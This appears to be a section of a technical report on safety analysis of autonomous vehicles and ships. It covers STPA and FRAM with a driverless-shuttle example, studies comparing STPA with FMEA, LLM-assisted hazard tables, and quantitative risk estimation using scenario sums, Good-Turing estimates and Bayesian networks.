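Analysts negate each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "the shuttle must not block the road to emergency vehicles". Leveson and Thomas advise against listing more than about seven to ten hazards, and against naming components in them. "Brake failure", for example, is a cause rather than a hazard, and an analyst who starts from it may never consider that a shuttle with working brakes could still hit someone.

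The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram with each controller above whatever it controls, so that commands run down the page and feedback runs up. In the shuttle's diagram, the brakes, steering and motor are at the bottom. The driving software is above them. It can command "stop" and "pull over", and it receives data from the camera and lidar. The remote operator is above the software and has a video picture and a single driving command, "continue". The company is at the top. It decides how many shuttles each operator looks after and receives incident reports.

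Sometimes the diagram alone exposes a flaw. Here it reveals the mismatch in the operator's authority, because it contains no command for moving a shuttle that has stopped in a bad place. Even when the diagram does show a command or feedback, the command may not be obeyed and the feedback may be incorrect. Analysts deal with those possibilities in the last step.

In the third step, they take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, gives four ways: a controller does not give the command, gives it when it causes a hazard, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or applies it for too long. For the shuttle, the analysis might begin like this:

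| | Software: "stop" | Software: "pull over" | Operator: "continue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | A person is in the path (H1) | The shuttle has stopped beyond a bend with free space at the kerb (H2) | The road ahead is clear and an ambulance is waiting behind (H3) |
| Given when harmful | The shuttle is on a narrow stretch with an ambulance behind and nothing in front (H3) | A person is under the vehicle, or a cyclist is beside it (H1) | A person is in front of the shuttle but outside the video picture (H1) |
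| Wrong timing or order | The command comes too late to stop short of the person (H1) | The shuttle starts to steer before it has checked the space beside it (H1) | Permission comes before a pedestrian has finished crossing (H1) |
| Wrong duration | The brakes release while the person is still in the path (H1) | The manoeuvre ends early and the rear of the shuttle sticks out into the lane (H2, H3) | Permission remains valid after the scene has changed (H1) |

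Each cell contains a command and a context in which that command is dangerous. "The shuttle pulls over" is harmless on its own but becomes an unsafe control action when a person is under the shuttle. Analysts then write a requirement for each entry, for example that the software must not command "pull over" after a collision until it has confirmed that nobody is under the shuttle.

That entry describes the Cruise crash and is easy to write after reading about it. Completing the table requires analysts to consider when pulling over could hurt people. But an analyst in 2022, with an empty cell labelled "pull over, given when harmful", would still have had to think of the trapped person unaided.

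The last step is to explain how each unsafe command could come about. Take the operator who lets the shuttle continue while a pedestrian is in front of it. The operator's picture of the scene could be wrong for several reasons:

- The video has frozen, and the screen still shows the empty road of a few seconds ago.
- No camera covers the ground directly in front of the bumper.
- The picture was correct when the operator checked it, but another shuttle then needed attention, and the operator came back and gave permission without looking again.
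- The company measures how quickly operators respond, and they have learned not to wait for a second look.

Only the frozen video involves anything like a fault, and even a short delay can be enough to create a hazard. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers more than four metres in three seconds, enough to step off the pavement and cross a three-metre lane.

Analysts also look for scenarios in which the controller gives a safe command but the process does not follow it. Suppose the operator gives permission, notices the pedestrian and cancels, but a poor connection delivers the two messages in the wrong order. The shuttle processes the cancellation first, when there is nothing to cancel, then acts on the permission and drives off. To address these scenarios, the company could stamp every video frame with its time, add a camera below the bumper, make permissions expire after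 two seconds, and number the messages so that the shuttle ignores old ones.

### When ordinary variation adds up

In STPA, analysts look for commands that are unsafe in their context. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, is meant for accidents in which everyone and everything performs more or less as usual. Analysts describe the work as a set of functions, such as "check the video" or "give permission". For each function, they record what starts it, what it produces, what must be true beforehand, what resources it uses, what supervises it and how much time it has. One function's output can start another, serve as its resource or set its time limit, so the functions form a network. The analysts then estimate how much each function normally varies and look for variations that reinforce one another.

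Suppose one operator handles 15 requests an hour from the shuttles at three minutes each, or 45 minutes of work. Rain makes the software less confident, so requests rise by a fifth to 18. Drops on the cameras also blur the video, so each request takes a fifth longer. Either change alone would bring the work to 54 minutes, which is manageable. Together they bring it to almost 65 minutes an hour, so the queue grows for as long as the rain lasts and stranded shuttles fill the road, even though nothing has failed and nobody has given a wrong command. FRAM is good at revealing combinations like this, but it doesn't rank them or give their probability, so analysts have to decide which of the many possible combinations to pursue.

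### What the comparisons found

Leveson and Thomas claim that in all of the many comparisons with older methods, STPA found every causal scenario the older methods found and many more, and took much less time and money. Independent studies support part of this claim and contradict the rest.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. Three groups of seven analysed the software controllers of three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. Each group used a different method on each system, after two hours of training in the method, and had two hours to write down safety requirements for the software. The students did not know what the experiment was meant to show. The averages were:

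| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The differences in the share of requirements found were statistically significant, and so was the extra time for STPA. The extra time did not make the groups less productive, because they also found more. They reported about 23% of the total per hour with STPA, 21% with FMEA and 16% with fault trees. With STPA they used nearly all of the two hours allowed, so they might have found more with more time. The students rated the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

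The students worked in groups of seven and each group handed in one list, so each average rests on only three lists. The three shares add up to 100%, which could happen only if no requirement appeared under two methods or if duplicates were counted separately. The figures therefore do not show how many of the FMEA requirements the STPA groups missed. Nobody graded the requirements by importance, and the task, finding requirements for software, suited STPA better than methods designed for hardware. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner acknowledge that students may not be representative of professionals. An engineer with twenty years of FMEA experience would bring skill in that method that a beginner lacks.

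*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) is a Swedish and Austrian case study of a system that warns a driver of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher, with about five years of experience in the field, analysed the system with STPA. Another, with 20 years in industry, then applied FMEA to the same documents without seeing the earlier results. By their count, STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21. Thirteen hazards were on both lists, nine came only from STPA and eight only from FMEA.

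These eight hazards contradict the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find. Most of them involved component failures or software errors, and so did most of the nine that only the STPA analyst found. Sulaman and colleagues saw no major difference in the types of hazard. STPA produced more detailed causes than FMEA, and its keywords led the analyst to delayed, missing and corrupted messages. Neither list contained a hazard caused by human error, although the system waits for a driver to react.

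Only one analyst used each method, so we cannot tell whether the differences came from the methods or the people. Two engineers who both used FMEA might also have agreed on only 13 hazards. The study is still good evidence against replacing one method with the other, because each analysis missed more than a quarter of the 30 hazards the two analysts found together.

Sun and Li (2021), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, considered all four methods for automatic emergency braking. They judged the methods with a framework from research on why people accept and use new technology. This is useful to a company choosing a method that its engineers will adopt, but acceptance doesn't show how well a method finds hazards. Sun and Li also discuss combining the methods, which fits the Swedish and Austrian results.

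The largest published example of STPA for a driverless car does not compare it with failure analysis. Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues (2017), in *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture*, analysed a fully automated vehicle that the supplier Continental was developing. They identified 24 types of accident, 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 scenarios that could lead to them. They rated the hazards under ISO 26262 before looking for unsafe control actions. For instance, they rated losing control of the steering on a motorway S3, E3 and C3, which makes it ASIL C. The study shows that engineers can fit STPA into the process they already have to follow. Zhong, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA*, have since used STPA with ISO 26262 for a whole passenger car.

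The Continental numbers are a poor measure of how good the analysis was. The team listed 176 hazards, while the handbook, published a year later, recommends at most ten. One of the 176 is that the vehicle loses steering control because it received wrong torque data, which by the handbook's rules combines a hazard with its cause. Another team could merge the 176 into ten or split them into 500 without changing how safe the car is.

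Counting hazards also gives every finding equal weight, but a list of 40 that omits the person under the taxi is worse than a list of ten that includes her. Leveson and Thomas report some blind tests in which the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident. Only STPA found the cause. This is stronger evidence than any count, but the handbook does not describe the cases, and it cites MIT workshop presentations for some of the comparisons. Readers cannot tell from the handbook how many such tests there were, or in how many nobody found the cause.

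The studies suggest that analysing control and interaction finds hazards and causes that a failure analysis of the same system misses, particularly in software and in the messages between parts. It also misses some that the failure analysis finds.

### Extending STPA to learned software

An ordinary control structure shows the driving software as a single box. If the shuttle's software does not command a stop for a pedestrian in a pale raincoat, the analyst can write that its process model was wrong. The reason probably lies in the choice of training images months earlier, which an analysis of the shuttle in operation may never examine.

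In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) found 31 studies that had combined STPA with machine learning, only two of which had modelled the software's development as well as its operation. They propose a version called DeepSTPA, which adds developers to the diagram as controllers and splits the neural network into its layers. They tried it on an emergency braking system that learns by trial and error in simulation, where a reward function scores its behaviour. One unsafe action they identified was a developer writing an incomplete reward function. For example, a function that rewards the car for avoiding collisions but omits a secondary goal could teach it to brake in ways nobody wanted.

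*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) is a similar extension for end-to-end driving, in which developers train the whole path from sensor data to planned movement together instead of building each part separately. It covers five stages: designing the training scenes, preparing the data, training, verification, and use on the road. The paper applies the four types of unsafe command at every stage, using the example of a motorway feature that drives by itself but can ask the driver to take over. In scene design, a command "not given" becomes a failure to include vehicles weaving across one another where slip roads join and leave. In training, developers may put so much weight on efficient cruising that the car merges badly.

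They then trace each entry back to its causes. The software may overlook small objects on the road, such as fallen cargo, because the training data contained too few of them, people labelled them badly, or the network's design loses small moving objects. Each cause needs a different remedy, so collecting more images would fix only the first.

Kou and colleagues give 14 unsafe control actions as examples, only three of which arise when the car is on the road. They conclude that traditional STPA would have missed most of the 14. They did not run a traditional analysis, and a thorough one could have found some of the same problems in its last step, by asking why the software's model of its surroundings was wrong. Leveson's model has always included development processes and organisations among the controls. UniSTPA's main contribution may be practical, because it includes the data team's decisions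 in the diagram, so analysts have to examine each one.

The extensions also use the idea of a command loosely. For example, DeepSTPA counts it as an unsafe control action when a filter in the network covers too large an area of the input and extracts too little information. This is a design error that a machine-learning engineer might find faster with an ordinary test. Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as more comprehensive than STPA, but also more complex and expensive. These ratings are their own judgements rather than measurements, and such judgements can vary with the methods being compared. Qi and colleagues rate the time and cost of ordinary STPA as "low" because they compare it with DeepSTPA, while Kou and colleagues rate them as "high" because they compare it with FMEA and fault trees.

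### Language models as analysts

Much of an STPA analysis consists of filling in tables, and engineers have started to use large language models for this. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) built free software that uses a language model to complete parts of the analysis. They tested it on real STPA models made by engineers and researchers, and report high accuracy and less manual work.

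Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, divide the work differently, between an ordinary program and a language model. The program creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe command. The model must fill each entry or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot overlook a combination as an engineer might, but it can still fill an entry badly. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

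A tool like this can also introduce errors. Tetteh and colleagues list several, such as citing a nonexistent safety standard, writing a requirement too vague to test ("the system should be safe"), or not recording which model produced each entry. They applied STPA to the tool and derived 29 rules, 21 for the content of an analysis and eight for the surrounding checks and records. On a set of test prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, the 21 content rules raised the average safety score by 79%, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference.

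They also had language models analyse the tool's design, to see whether the same rules would emerge. A stronger pair of models recovered 18 of the 21 content rules and all eight of the others. A weaker pair recovered 12 of the content rules and three of the others. This suggests that the quality of the analysis depends heavily on the model, and newer models may do better still. But the scoring program searched for key phrases, so it measured whether a rule was mentioned, not whether the reasoning behind it was sound. When a language model scored the same material as a cross-check, its agreement with the program was only 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

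An obvious safeguard is to ask several models and compare their answers. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement between models that had only given the same controllers different names, so Tetteh and colleagues changed it to measure how many words two entries share. The new measure still misses many paraphrases. When they compared meanings as a cross-check, the match rates were 43 to 61 percentage points higher. Models can also agree because they make the same mistakes. In experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, networks trained on the same images tended to do this, and language models trained on the same accident reports may well miss the same hazards. A language model can help an engineer fill in a large table quickly, but someone who knows the shuttle's route still has to read it.

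### Objections and replies

Engineers often object that STPA does not produce probabilities. It has no step corresponding to FMEA's risk priority number, as Sulaman and colleagues point out, so a team with 129 scenarios has no built-in way to decide which to tackle first. Leveson and Thomas reply that probabilities make sense only for random events, and that software errors and human decisions are not random. They also distrust the probabilities that engineers do calculate. The maker of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries determined that a cell would vent once in ten million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

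They suggest ranking each finding by the losses it could lead to instead of by probability. This does not separate the findings well. In the collision-avoidance study, 16 of the 22 hazards from STPA received the highest severity rating, and most entries in the shuttle's table could lead to a death. The team at Continental took a more practical approach, using STPA to find the hazards and ISO 26262 to rate them. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues call the two complementary. The rating still has the problems with controllability and learned software described earlier, so the combination is better at finding hazards than at ranking them.

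Another objection is that the result depends on who does the analysis. The four types of unsafe command are fixed, but the analysts supply the contexts, and a team with no cyclists may not think of a cyclist beside the shuttle. In *Developing STPA Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) responds with a more formal way of building scenarios, aimed partly at new analysts who get stuck. Reviewers can check its structure for gaps, which should reduce the differences between teams. This dependence on the analysts is a reason to have a second team repeat part of any important analysis, but not to prefer HAZOP or FMEA, which have the same weakness.

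Analysts also cannot prove that an STPA analysis is complete. Qi and colleagues note that the four types cover every way in which a command can be unsafe, but this applies only to commands in the control structure diagram. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that the diagram does not usually show physical relationships, such as which components are close together or how a fire would spread. The splash of mud that covers the shuttle's camera and lidar at once is one such case. An engineer who walks around the vehicle with a list of common causes is more likely to think of it than one who works only from the diagram.

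We can make a rough estimate of what both analysts missed in the collision-avoidance study, using a method that biologists use to count fish. The FMEA list contained 13 of the 22 hazards on the STPA list, or 59%. If it also contained 59% of all the hazards there were, then its 21 hazards imply a total of

21 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 36.

The two analysts found 30 between them, which leaves about six that neither found. The estimate assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find and that the two lists are independent. But obvious hazards tend to end up on both lists, so the true number missed is probably higher. This was also a fairly simple system with a driver on board. A team that has run two analyses can use the calculation to judge roughly how far to trust them, though not to identify the missing hazards.

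The last objection is the amount of work. A system with ten controllers and six commands each has

10 × 6 × 4 = 240

cells to consider. If a quarter of them contain one unsafe command, and each of those has about five scenarios, as at Continental, the team has 300 scenarios to investigate. Tetteh and colleagues consider cost, and not value, to be what holds the method back. The Stuttgart students needed about a quarter more time than with FMEA, which contradicts the claim that STPA is much cheaper, although they were beginners working on small systems.

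Leveson and Thomas recommend starting the analysis before the design is settled, with a few controllers and broad commands, and adding detail as the design develops. A team that discovers at that stage that the operator needs a camera below the bumper can change a drawing instead of recalling the fleet after launch, a saving that a two-hour experiment does not measure. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which proposes the method for developers of advanced AI models, estimates that someone who already works in system safety can become familiar with it within a few weeks. It recommends a small pilot to establish the costs and benefits before a company commits. For the shuttle, the operator's "continue" command would make a sensible pilot, because it has only four cells and a failure analysis of the vehicle would probably leave it out.

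## Can the risk be calculated before and during operation?

An STPA table shows how a command could hurt someone, but not how often it will. This is a practical problem for crewless ships, because the assessment procedure of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, calls for accident probabilities. Manzur Tirado, Brown and Valdez Banda (2020), in *Risk and Safety Management of Autonomous Systems*, preferred STPA to the other methods they compared but found that it could not fully satisfy that procedure. They considered the methods that do give probabilities too simple to trust. Among other things, they suggested combining STPA with such methods, and some engineers have done so. Others start from traffic data and calculate the risk directly.

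### Adding up the scenarios

The direct calculation divides operation into scenarios, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van", and adds up what each contributes:

risk = sum over all scenarios of (frequency × probability of harm in the scenario × severity of the harm)

The table applies this to three scenarios for the shuttle over a million hours of service, which is about what 250 shuttles complete in a year. All the figures are invented. Severity is in equivalent deaths, where a death counts as 1 and a slight injury as 0.01.

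| Scenario | Occurrences | Chance of harm each time | Harmful events | Average severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| The shuttle brakes hard for a drifting bag and a passenger falls | 50,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| The shuttle stops beyond a bend and a van hits it | 2,000 | 1 in 500 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
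| Total | | | | | 0.90 |

Suppose the engineers make the braking more sensitive. The shuttle hits half as many pedestrians but brakes hard for 40% more bags. The pedestrian row falls to 0.10, while the passenger row rises to 0.70 and the total to 1.00. The change makes the shuttle more dangerous overall, which nobody would notice by looking only at the pedestrian scenario.

That conclusion depends on the severity weights, which traffic data cannot determine. If a slight injury counts as 0.002 of a death instead of 0.01, the same change lowers the total from 0.50 to 0.44.

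### How BMW did it

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed published calculation for a car already on the road. It describes the method behind BMW's first approved system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. BMW sets separate limits for injuries of any kind, for severe or fatal injuries, and for deaths, so it doesn't need to weight them by severity. At each level, the system must cause fewer per hour than human drivers do, with a margin. The count excludes collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent, so it is narrower than Koopman and Widen's "any adverse outcome".

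The method splits the probability of harm into three parts: the chance that the system misbehaves in the scenario, the chance that this leads to a collision, and the chance that the collision injures someone. Each term has its own source:

- **Frequency of the scenario:** recordings from cars that customers already drive.
- **Misbehaviour:** test drives with the new sensors, plus staged encounters on a test track for situations that are rare in traffic.
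- **Collision:** simple physics or simulation.
- **Injury:** accident statistics and crash simulations. One common technique, which *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes, looks up the likely injuries from the type of collision and the sudden change in speed.

For a continuous task, such as following a lorry, engineers instead use the share of driving time spent on it and the number of failures per hour.

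Misbehaviour is the hardest term to measure because it should be very rare. BMW's solution is to test the sensors separately and calculate how their errors combine. In one example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. Over 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Zero misses do not prove a zero miss rate, so Werling and colleagues estimate each rate as (misses + 1) ÷ (encounters + 2), which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same person is about

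(1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3) ÷ 1002² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

A team that tested only the complete car would need about 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate.

This saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose each sensor misses one person in 500, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.05, far lower than Gottschalk and colleagues measured between neural networks. Their formula then gives a 10⁻⁴ chance that a particular pair fails together, which is almost nine times the risk from all three pairs combined under independence. BMW's framework therefore calls for training the three channels on separate data and modelling any causes of failure they share.

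A second example follows a complete scenario, in which another vehicle partly blocks the lane. It occurs once every 50 hours. In 100,000 simulated cases, the average probability of a severe or fatal injury is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, so the risk is

0.02 per hour × 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

In the example, the benchmark for human drivers is 150 such injuries per billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The risk from this one scenario is therefore seven times the risk allowed for the whole system.

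The engineers then vary the inputs to see which ones matter. The car's speed affects the risk most, while more accurate control would hardly help. They reject a lower top speed because drivers could then rarely use the system. They also keep the short delay that filters out false detections, since without it the car would brake unnecessarily more often. The recordings show that vehicles usually intrude because the next lane is congested, so the engineers limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in that lane. BMW simplified the numbers for publication, but the example shows how a calculation can lead engineers to a remedy that a list of hazards might not suggest.

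### How far off can the estimate be?

In *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) of the Dutch research institute TNO calculated the uncertainty of such estimates. Twenty experienced drivers each drove a 50-kilometre route six times, producing 63 hours of recordings. The researchers extracted three types of scenario from the recordings and simulated thousands of variations of each, with a simple cruise controller operating the vehicle.

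| Scenario | Times per hour | Crash probability | Crashes per hour | Uncertainty of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead slows down | 20.6 | 0.73% | 0.151 | ± 22% |
| Another car cuts in | 4.7 | 0.19% | 0.009 | ± 75% |
| The car approaches a slower vehicle | 4.6 | 0.92% | 0.043 | ± 56% |

The crash rates are high because the controller was deliberately basic and no driver intervened, so they are less informative than their uncertainties. For the crash probabilities, the uncertainty from having only 63 hours of traffic was 11 to 38 times as large as the uncertainty from the limited number of simulations, so spending more computing time on simulations would have barely reduced the total uncertainty.

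A single event could also change the estimate. Shortly before the 37th hour, someone driving at 100 km/h came up behind a vehicle travelling at 41 km/h. Adding that encounter visibly raised the estimated risk of approaching slower vehicles, because most simulated crashes come from such extreme cases. A safer system would crash only in even more extreme cases, so estimating its risk would need far more data.

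*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) raises a different objection to TNO's approach, arguing that the automated vehicle itself affects how often a scenario occurs. If the shuttle leaves a longer gap than human drivers do, for example, more cars will cut in front of it. Frequencies recorded with people driving are then wrong for the shuttle, however many hours the recordings cover.

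### Scenarios nobody has seen

TNO's error margins do not cover types of scenario that never appeared in the recordings. De Gelder and Op den Camp leave open how to account for these missing types, and compare the problem to one in ecology, where biologists estimate how many species they have not yet found.

The standard tool is an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and that also carries Alan Turing's name. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains it with an urn of coloured balls: after a number of draws, what is the chance that the next ball has a new colour? The Good-Turing answer is

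types seen exactly once ÷ all observations.

Suppose the shuttle has logged 10,000 encounters, and 40 types appear only once, such as a loose horse and a man carrying a ladder. The chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about 40 ÷ 10,000, or 0.4%. This is because any logged encounter, had it come last, would have been new at that point only if its type appears nowhere else in the log, which is true of 40 of the 10,000.

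More driving lowers this figure, at a rate that depends on how rare the remaining types are. In two hypothetical towns, unusual types make up 0.4% of all encounters. In the first town, each of these types turns up once in 100,000 encounters. The second town has a long tail. Its 0.4% is divided equally among four groups of types, and each type turns up once in 100,000, one million, ten million or 100 million encounters, depending on its group.

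| Encounters logged | Share still unseen, first town | Share still unseen, long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.36% | 0.39% |
| 100,000 | 0.15% | 0.33% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 0 | 0.23% |

In the second town, a hundred times as much driving reduces the unseen share by less than half. After 10,000 encounters, the shuttle company could not tell which kind of town it was in, because it would expect about 36 single sightings in the first and 39 in the second. Real roads probably resemble the second town. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes the conditions a vehicle's perception must handle as long-tailed, and says it is impossible to anticipate every rare case.

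One sighting is also too few to test a response. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to all conditions that a system has encountered fewer than a chosen number of times. If 25 types appear exactly twice in the shuttle's log, the Good-Turing method estimates that types seen once will make up 2 × 25 ÷ 10,000, or 0.5%, of future encounters. Including new types, 0.9% of future encounters would involve types that the shuttle had encountered at most once. A company could use this figure to decide where to collect more data, or when the machine should not act on its own.

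The estimate assumes that future encounters come from the same mixture as past ones, so a summer log is of little use for predicting encounters in January. It also depends on how analysts classify the encounters. If they classify the man with the ladder as a "pedestrian", the count of single sightings falls by one, although the shuttle has learned nothing.

Most importantly, 0.4% is a share of encounters and not a risk, and many rare events are harmless or easy to handle. If the shuttle has ten encounters an hour, about 40,000 encounters in a million hours will be of new types. If harm has an average severity of 0.1 when it occurs, the unseen scenarios add 0.04 to the earlier total of 0.90 when one new encounter in 100,000 hurts somebody, and 4 when one in 1,000 does. Nobody can measure the probability that a new encounter will hurt somebody in advance, because these events have not happened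 yet.

### Putting machines and people in one model

Scenario sums usually treat the system's response as a single probability. A Bayesian network breaks that probability down by cause, using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each effect given its causes. Engineers can convert a fault tree into a Bayesian network fairly easily, and Werling and colleagues give two reasons to do so: fault trees allow only yes-or-no events, and they can have difficulty with causes that affect several parts at once.

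Suppose a pedestrian is standing in front of the stopped shuttle. The shuttle drives off only if the lidar, the camera and the remote operator all miss the person. It rains 10% of the time. Each sensor misses one person in 100 in the rain and one in 10,000 in dry weather. The operator also gets more requests when it rains, and so overlooks 20% of people on the video, compared with 2% in dry weather.

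An analyst who multiplied the average figures would expect all three to miss one pedestrian in 22 million. A network with an arrow from rain to each of the three gives

(0.1 × 0.01² × 0.2) + (0.9 × 0.0001² × 0.02) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶,

or one in 500,000, which is 44 times as many. The network also works backwards. If both sensors have missed someone, the probability that it was raining is 99.9%.

The model's accuracy depends on the causal links the analyst includes, so an analyst who overlooked rain would get a wrong answer with high confidence. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) offers a partial remedy. Its method uses a statistical test to find recorded scenes that a network modelling lidar performance explains badly. Experts examine those scenes for a missing cause, add it to the network and test again. This can uncover overlooked causes,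 but only those that occurred in the recordings.

*Survey of Bayesian Networks Applications to Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes a similar network centred on people, which Thieme and Utne developed for underwater vehicles. It links technical, human and organisational factors to mission risk and is meant to show how an operator's performance and the vehicle's affect each other.

The structure of such a model can come from an analysis of what the people and the machine each have to do. Researchers at UCLA and the Norwegian university NTNU developed a method for this in *Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety*. It covers ships that shore crews supervise or steer, sometimes switching between the two during a voyage. The analyst first draws the sequence of events in a possible collision, including those that involve the ship's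 software or the operators, then analyses the tasks of people and machine together. For the shuttle, this would show that the operator's task "check the road" depends on the software's task "send current video", so a frozen picture can make both tasks fail.

Other models divide the operator's work into stages. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes IDAC, which separates taking in information, deciding and acting, and places all three in the context of a crew. This helps analysts choose a remedy, because a better screen will not help an operator who saw the pedestrian but pressed the wrong button. Error probabilities are harder to find because no one has decades of records on people who supervise ten driverless shuttles, so analysts have to rely largely on expert judgement.

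### Letting the machine estimate its own risk

A calculation before release has to cover every condition the machine might meet, so designers often assume the worst. The shuttle might pass every parked van at 20 km/h in case a child is behind it, even at three in the morning. Schneider and colleagues propose that the machine instead keep updating two assessments, one of the dangers around it and one of its own current abilities. It could then slow down when school ends or when its camera gets dirty, and drive faster at other times.

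Ship researchers have taken this furthest. *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships* (2022) combines STPA with a Bayesian network, much as Manzur Tirado and colleagues had suggested. STPA supplies the hazards and their causes, the network turns them into a risk estimate that changes with conditions, and a controller uses the estimate to run the ship. In *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships* (2023), Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues compared such a controller with data from a crewed ship on two coastal routes and found that it chose similar speeds and manoeuvres. This is encouraging, but results from two ordinary routes are weak evidence of how the controller would behave in a rare emergency.

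A newer system uses the risk estimate to choose the route. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (Gezer, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) simulates a 36-metre research vessel entering the narrow harbour of Kristiansund in Norway. The planner builds a tree of possible routes from the ship's position. At points along each branch, a Bayesian network estimates the probability and severity of a collision and of running aground. Its inputs include the water depth, the distance to the shore, the ship's heading, and how soon and how closely other vessels will pass.

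The planner converts these estimates into a score. Each of five levels of severity has a weight, from 0 for negligible through 4, 16 and 64 to 256 for catastrophic, which covers a death or the loss of the ship. The average weight, divided by 256, gives each hazard a score between 0 and 1. The planner then combines the two scores:

1 − (1 − collision score) × (1 − grounding score).

The planner rejects any stretch of route where the combined score exceeds 0.15 at a sampled point. For instance, a collision score of 0.10 and a grounding score of 0.08 combine to 0.17, so the planner rejects the stretch, although either hazard alone would have passed. Among the remaining routes, it looks for one that balances distance, accumulated risk and sharp turns. It replans as other vessels move, and in the simulation the route changed accordingly. An operator on shore can also view the tree as a map that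 shows whether collision or grounding makes a place dangerous.

Time limits how thorough the search can be. The number of risk calculations grows with the square of the number of points in the tree, so a search with twice as many points takes four times as long. A more detailed network takes longer to evaluate, so the search has to be coarser. The planner also assumes that other vessels hold their course and speed until the next plan. This assumption is least reliable when another captain is also trying to avoid a collision.

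The greater problem is that the machine usually estimates risk with the same sensors it uses to drive. Suppose someone is in the shuttle's path at one moment in 1,000, and the sensors miss 2% of people in clear air but half of them in fog. When the sensors detect nobody, the chance that someone is there is about one in 50,000 in clear air and one in 2,000 in fog. A shuttle that does not detect the fog will use the first figure, underestimate the risk by a factor of 25, and drive faster than it would if it had detected the fog.

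Outside sources can help, such as a weather station that reports the fog or a camera on a lamp post that detects the pedestrian. Schneider and colleagues include such sources in their design, but they say the link between uncertain perception and the risk estimate still needs research. Until researchers understand that link, it is safer to use a risk estimate only to make the machine more cautious than its fixed limits require, although the shuttle would then give up some of the speed that the estimate was meant to allow.

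### Can the simulations be trusted?

Most of these calculations rely on simulation, because nobody can stage thousands of near-collisions with real people. Engineers check a simulation mainly by running the same cases in reality. Werling and colleagues recommend comparing the results from a sample of the simulated cases with the behaviour of the actual vehicle.

If simulated and real results differ, engineers need to know which part of the simulation is wrong. They can look for it by replacing simulated parts with real ones, one at a time. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared pure simulation, a real vehicle connected to a simulated world, a mixture of real and virtual surroundings, and real-world tests. If the shuttle stops correctly in simulation but fails once it has a real camera, the simulated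 images were probably too clean. If it fails only on a real road, the brake model is a more likely cause.

The way people drive in simulators also needs checking. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares how people drive in CARLA, a widely used simulator, with real traffic filmed by drones. This matters for any simulated test in which a driver has to take over, because people may react differently when they know they cannot be hurt.

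Rare failures are the hardest to check. If a simulation predicts that the shuttle will fail to stop once in 1,000 encounters, 100 successful stops on a test track are consistent with that prediction, but also with a failure rate of 3%. Engineers learn more from measurements than from counting passes and failures. If the distance at which the camera detects a dummy typically varies by ten metres, 100 trials determine the average to within about two metres. That is precise enough to show whether the simulated camera detects the dummy from five metres too far away. BMW's framework records detection distances partly because a late detection may still prevent a crash or make it less severe.

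Testers save time by concentrating on difficult cases, so the failure rate in their tests differs from the failure rate on the road. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) points out that testers also need to know how often each kind of case occurs in service. TNO's researchers corrected for the difference by weighting each simulated crash by how likely its conditions were in real traffic.

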